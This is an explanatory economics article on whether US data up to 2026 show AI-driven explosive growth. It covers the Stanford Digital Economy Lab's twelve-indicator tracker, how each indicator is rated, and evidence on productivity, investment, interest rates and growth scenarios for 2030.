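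## What the tests and newer indicators show on data up to 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a version of Nordhaus's tests on current US data. Its Transformation Tracker, formerly the Takeoff Tracker, follows 12 indicators of AI-driven explosive growth. The team includes Philip Trammell, who wrote the survey of growth theory with Korinek. On 1 July 2026, the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence of such growth, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

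### From six tests to twelve indicators

The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's production tests: whether productivity growth is rising, whether capital's share of income is rising, and whether information capital is a growing share of the capital stock. It measures information capital with three series, one for equipment and two for software and research.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab drops the capital-output ratio because it could move either way, and the elasticity of substitution because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also drops mismeasurement because there are no regular estimates of the growth that official accounts miss. The lab plans to fill that gap with GDP-B, its project on what goods are worth to consumers. As part of GDP-B, it measures how much money people would want in return for giving up generative AI. According to the lab's *AI Economic Indicators*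 website, the average user's valuation rose between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July 2026.

The lab adds the growth of output and of output per hour, both of which should rise in any growth explosion. It also adds real interest rates, two measures of capital's share along supply chains, and two measures of energy.

### How the lab rates an indicator

The lab checks whether the latest data lie unusually far above the indicator's level in 2010. It does this in five steps:

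1. It converts each share into the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder, so that a rising share never hits a ceiling. Growth rates need no conversion.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fit allows for deviations from the trend that last several periods.
3. It uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories and refits the trend to each, which accounts for uncertainty about the trend.
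4. It simulates values for the years after 2019, but centres them on the trend's 2010 level instead of extending the trend.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

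The ratings on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Indicator | Rating | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
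| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not clearly outside its historical range |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
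| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its average |

Six of the 12 indicators earned a mild or strong rating, and none was contradictory. If all 12 had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would probably have earned such a rating by chance. The excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because several indicators tend to move together and some were already rising long before generative AI.

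The ratings have been stable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven neutral, three mild and two strong ratings in May. By July, only the rating for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild. In November the project's website still reported no decisive evidence. The lab has promised a working paper that describes the method in more detail.

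### Old trends can earn a strong rating

Both strong ratings went to indicators that kept rising as they had before 2019. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since the 1990s, from 35% in 2010 to nearly 40% in 2026. If 95% of the simulated values lie below 38%, the indicator gets a strong rating even though its pace has not changed.

The lab chose this rule because it wants to count persistent trends as evidence. Nordhaus's model partly supports this choice. If the elasticity is above one and effective capital per worker grows steadily, the logarithm in step 1 rises in a straight line, so the early approach to a singularity would look like an old trend continuing. But a slow rise in housing costs or profit margins would look the same. To link a rising capital share to AI, one would want to see it accelerate, but the lab reports no acceleration in either series.

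The mild rating for information-processing equipment has a similar weakness. The share of such equipment in business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered, so much of the movement came before generative AI. The US economy also reached the present share in the early 2000s without a growth explosion.

### Productivity and labour's share in late 2026

Output per hour in US non-farm businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.2% a year that the Bureau reported in March for the current business cycle, which began in late 2019.

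Single quarters are much less informative. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate for that quarter in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official release as reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

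That release also points to a lower labour share. Unit labour costs, what firms pay workers per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Labour's share equals unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it fell unless prices dropped at least as fast. If prices rose at an annual rate of 2.5% and labour's share began at 60%, the share fell by about half a percentage point in the quarter. One quarter is too short to establish a trend.

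Economists disagree about whether AI is already raising productivity. The March productivity figures included large upward revisions because statisticians found that people had worked fewer hours than first estimated. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took the new data as a sign of gains from AI. An Economist article published in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, pointed instead to tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment. When fewer people work in low-productivity jobs, average productivity rises even if nobody produces more.

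Comparing industries, as Nordhaus did when he looked for productivity gains outside IT, can help separate these explanations. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time. If AI were behind the faster growth, the gap should have widened. They add that gains from new technologies have often lagged investment by years, so the fact that the gap has not widened is not strong evidence about the future.

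### Investment and energy

AI shows up much more clearly in investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expect roughly twice that in 2026. Soto and colleagues find that software and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, although in some quarters equipment imports cancelled much of the effect. This growth does not yet show that AI works as hoped, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its computers later make anyone more productive.

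Wachter and Wachter calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the spending. They start from the premise that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, so they assume the firms expect a boom and choose its size to match the investment projected through 2027. The required boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. They then allow a 50% chance of another such boom in each of two years.

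In this calculation, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8% to 39% of the economy, depending on how many booms occur. Even the low end would be a large effect. But the calculation uses the firms' spending to predict future productivity, so it will overstate growth if the firms have misjudged demand.

The Stanford lab tracks energy because an economy that rapidly adds machines would probably need much more power, even if each machine became more efficient. So far only electricity generation has picked up, and only slightly.

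### Real interest rates

Explosive growth should raise real interest rates for two reasons. The first is that capital becomes more productive. In Nordhaus's model, a unit of capital earns αY/K − d, where α is capital's share of income, Y/K is output per unit of capital and d is the rate at which capital wears out. As the economy approaches a singularity, α rises and eventually Y/K does too, so the return rises. Suppose machines improve by 10% a year, the labour force is fixed, the economy invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. When growth reaches 20% a year and α reaches 80%, the return on capital is about 75% a year. In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus has interest rates falling to zero, which contradicts his own equations.

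The other reason is that people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. This could raise rates before growth itself changes. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish formalised this argument in 2025. They point out that a high risk of human extinction from AI would also raise rates, because people would see less point in saving. They use inflation-linked bonds and surveys from many countries to show that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates.

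A simple version of the argument assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once their consumption has doubled. The real interest rate then equals their impatience plus the growth they expect:

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption

With impatience of 1% a year and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 15%, they would expect consumption to grow by an average of 8.5% a year over the decade. The ten-year rate should then be about 9.5%, which would be easy to detect.

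But if people see only a 10% chance of the jump, the same assumptions give a ten-year rate of about 3.5%. Government borrowing or central bank policy could easily raise rates by half a percentage point. Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from a richer model, in which expected long-term growth is about 7% a year but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points. The current mild rating could therefore mean that investors take explosive growth seriously or that they ignore it. The absence of very high rates suggests, though, that few of them regard it as certain within a decade.

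### Machines that make machines

Capital's share of national income could stay moderate even if one group of industries became able to expand without workers. The lab's network-adjusted capital shares are meant to detect this. They measure the share of spending on each good that ultimately pays for capital across its whole supply chain.

Suppose an electronics maker spends 30 cents of each dollar of sales on wages and 30 cents on supplies, and the owners of its capital receive the other 40 cents. If half of the money spent on supplies eventually pays for capital, the network-adjusted share is

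40 + (0.5 × 30) = 55 cents in the dollar

If the company replaced all its workers with machines at the same total cost, the share would rise to 85%. The remaining 15 cents would still pay the people who mine the metals, generate the power and drive the trucks. The share can reach 100% only if no stage of the chain uses labour. The supply of labour would then no longer limit how fast machines could produce more machines.

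The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever sector has the highest value, and neither has risen. High profits could raise the share without any automation, so a rise would need careful interpretation, but the flat readings give no sign that a production loop is closing.

### The price of AI and the industries that use it

AI can transform the economy only if the industries that buy it use it heavily. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary conference paper, proposes measuring AI's spread by the cost of using AI capital and the share of income that it earns.

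AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the price of a token from leading models fell by about 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% a year after adjusting for the models' growing abilities. Both estimates are based on 19 model releases, and the confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 14% to 56%. The adjustment also divides prices by a benchmark score with an arbitrary zero point, so a different scale would give a different rate.

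Software capital's share of income has risen sharply in the United States since 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. In other industries, digital capital's share has risen modestly. National accounts exaggerate this difference. When a bank rents AI through the cloud, statisticians record an expense for the bank and capital income for the cloud company, so the bank appears to use less capital than it does. Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back and find a smaller difference, although their data do not separate AI from other cloud services. The lab's supply-chain measure largely avoids this problem because it counts the capital behind purchased services.

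Cheaper AI need not raise capital's share. Using data from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimate elasticities below one and simulate a 10% annual fall in the price of computing and software. In the simulation, these inputs' share of costs falls almost to zero within 30 years, much as food's share of spending fell when food became cheaper, and labour's share rises. They caution that AI could change how firms combine tasks, in which case past elasticities would no longer apply.

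### What the indicators could show by 2030

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give an idea of how large the changes would have to be. In them, AI takes over or assists with a growing share of cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs. They differ in how much of this work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
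|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net return on capital | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be very hard to detect because AI lowers labour's share by 0.6 percentage points by 2030, about as much as the trend Nordhaus found after 2000 would lower it in 15 months. The extreme scenario would be obvious in almost every series. But growth passes 15% while capital's share is still only 55%, so anyone waiting for that share to reach Nordhaus's 80% threshold could miss such a takeoff.

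Even the extreme scenario is not a singularity. It ends in 2030, and the model cannot produce growth that accelerates without limit, because in it research still depends on physical tasks and robots do not improve rapidly. According to the paper, the model therefore probably underestimates AI's effect on innovation. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI, but the figure ranges from 21% to 43% under other assumptions about how quickly the economy can add capital. The model may also underestimate the return on capital, because it leaves out the link between expected growth and saving.

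All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's abilities and use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the mostly neutral ratings of July 2026 are what one would expect in any of them.
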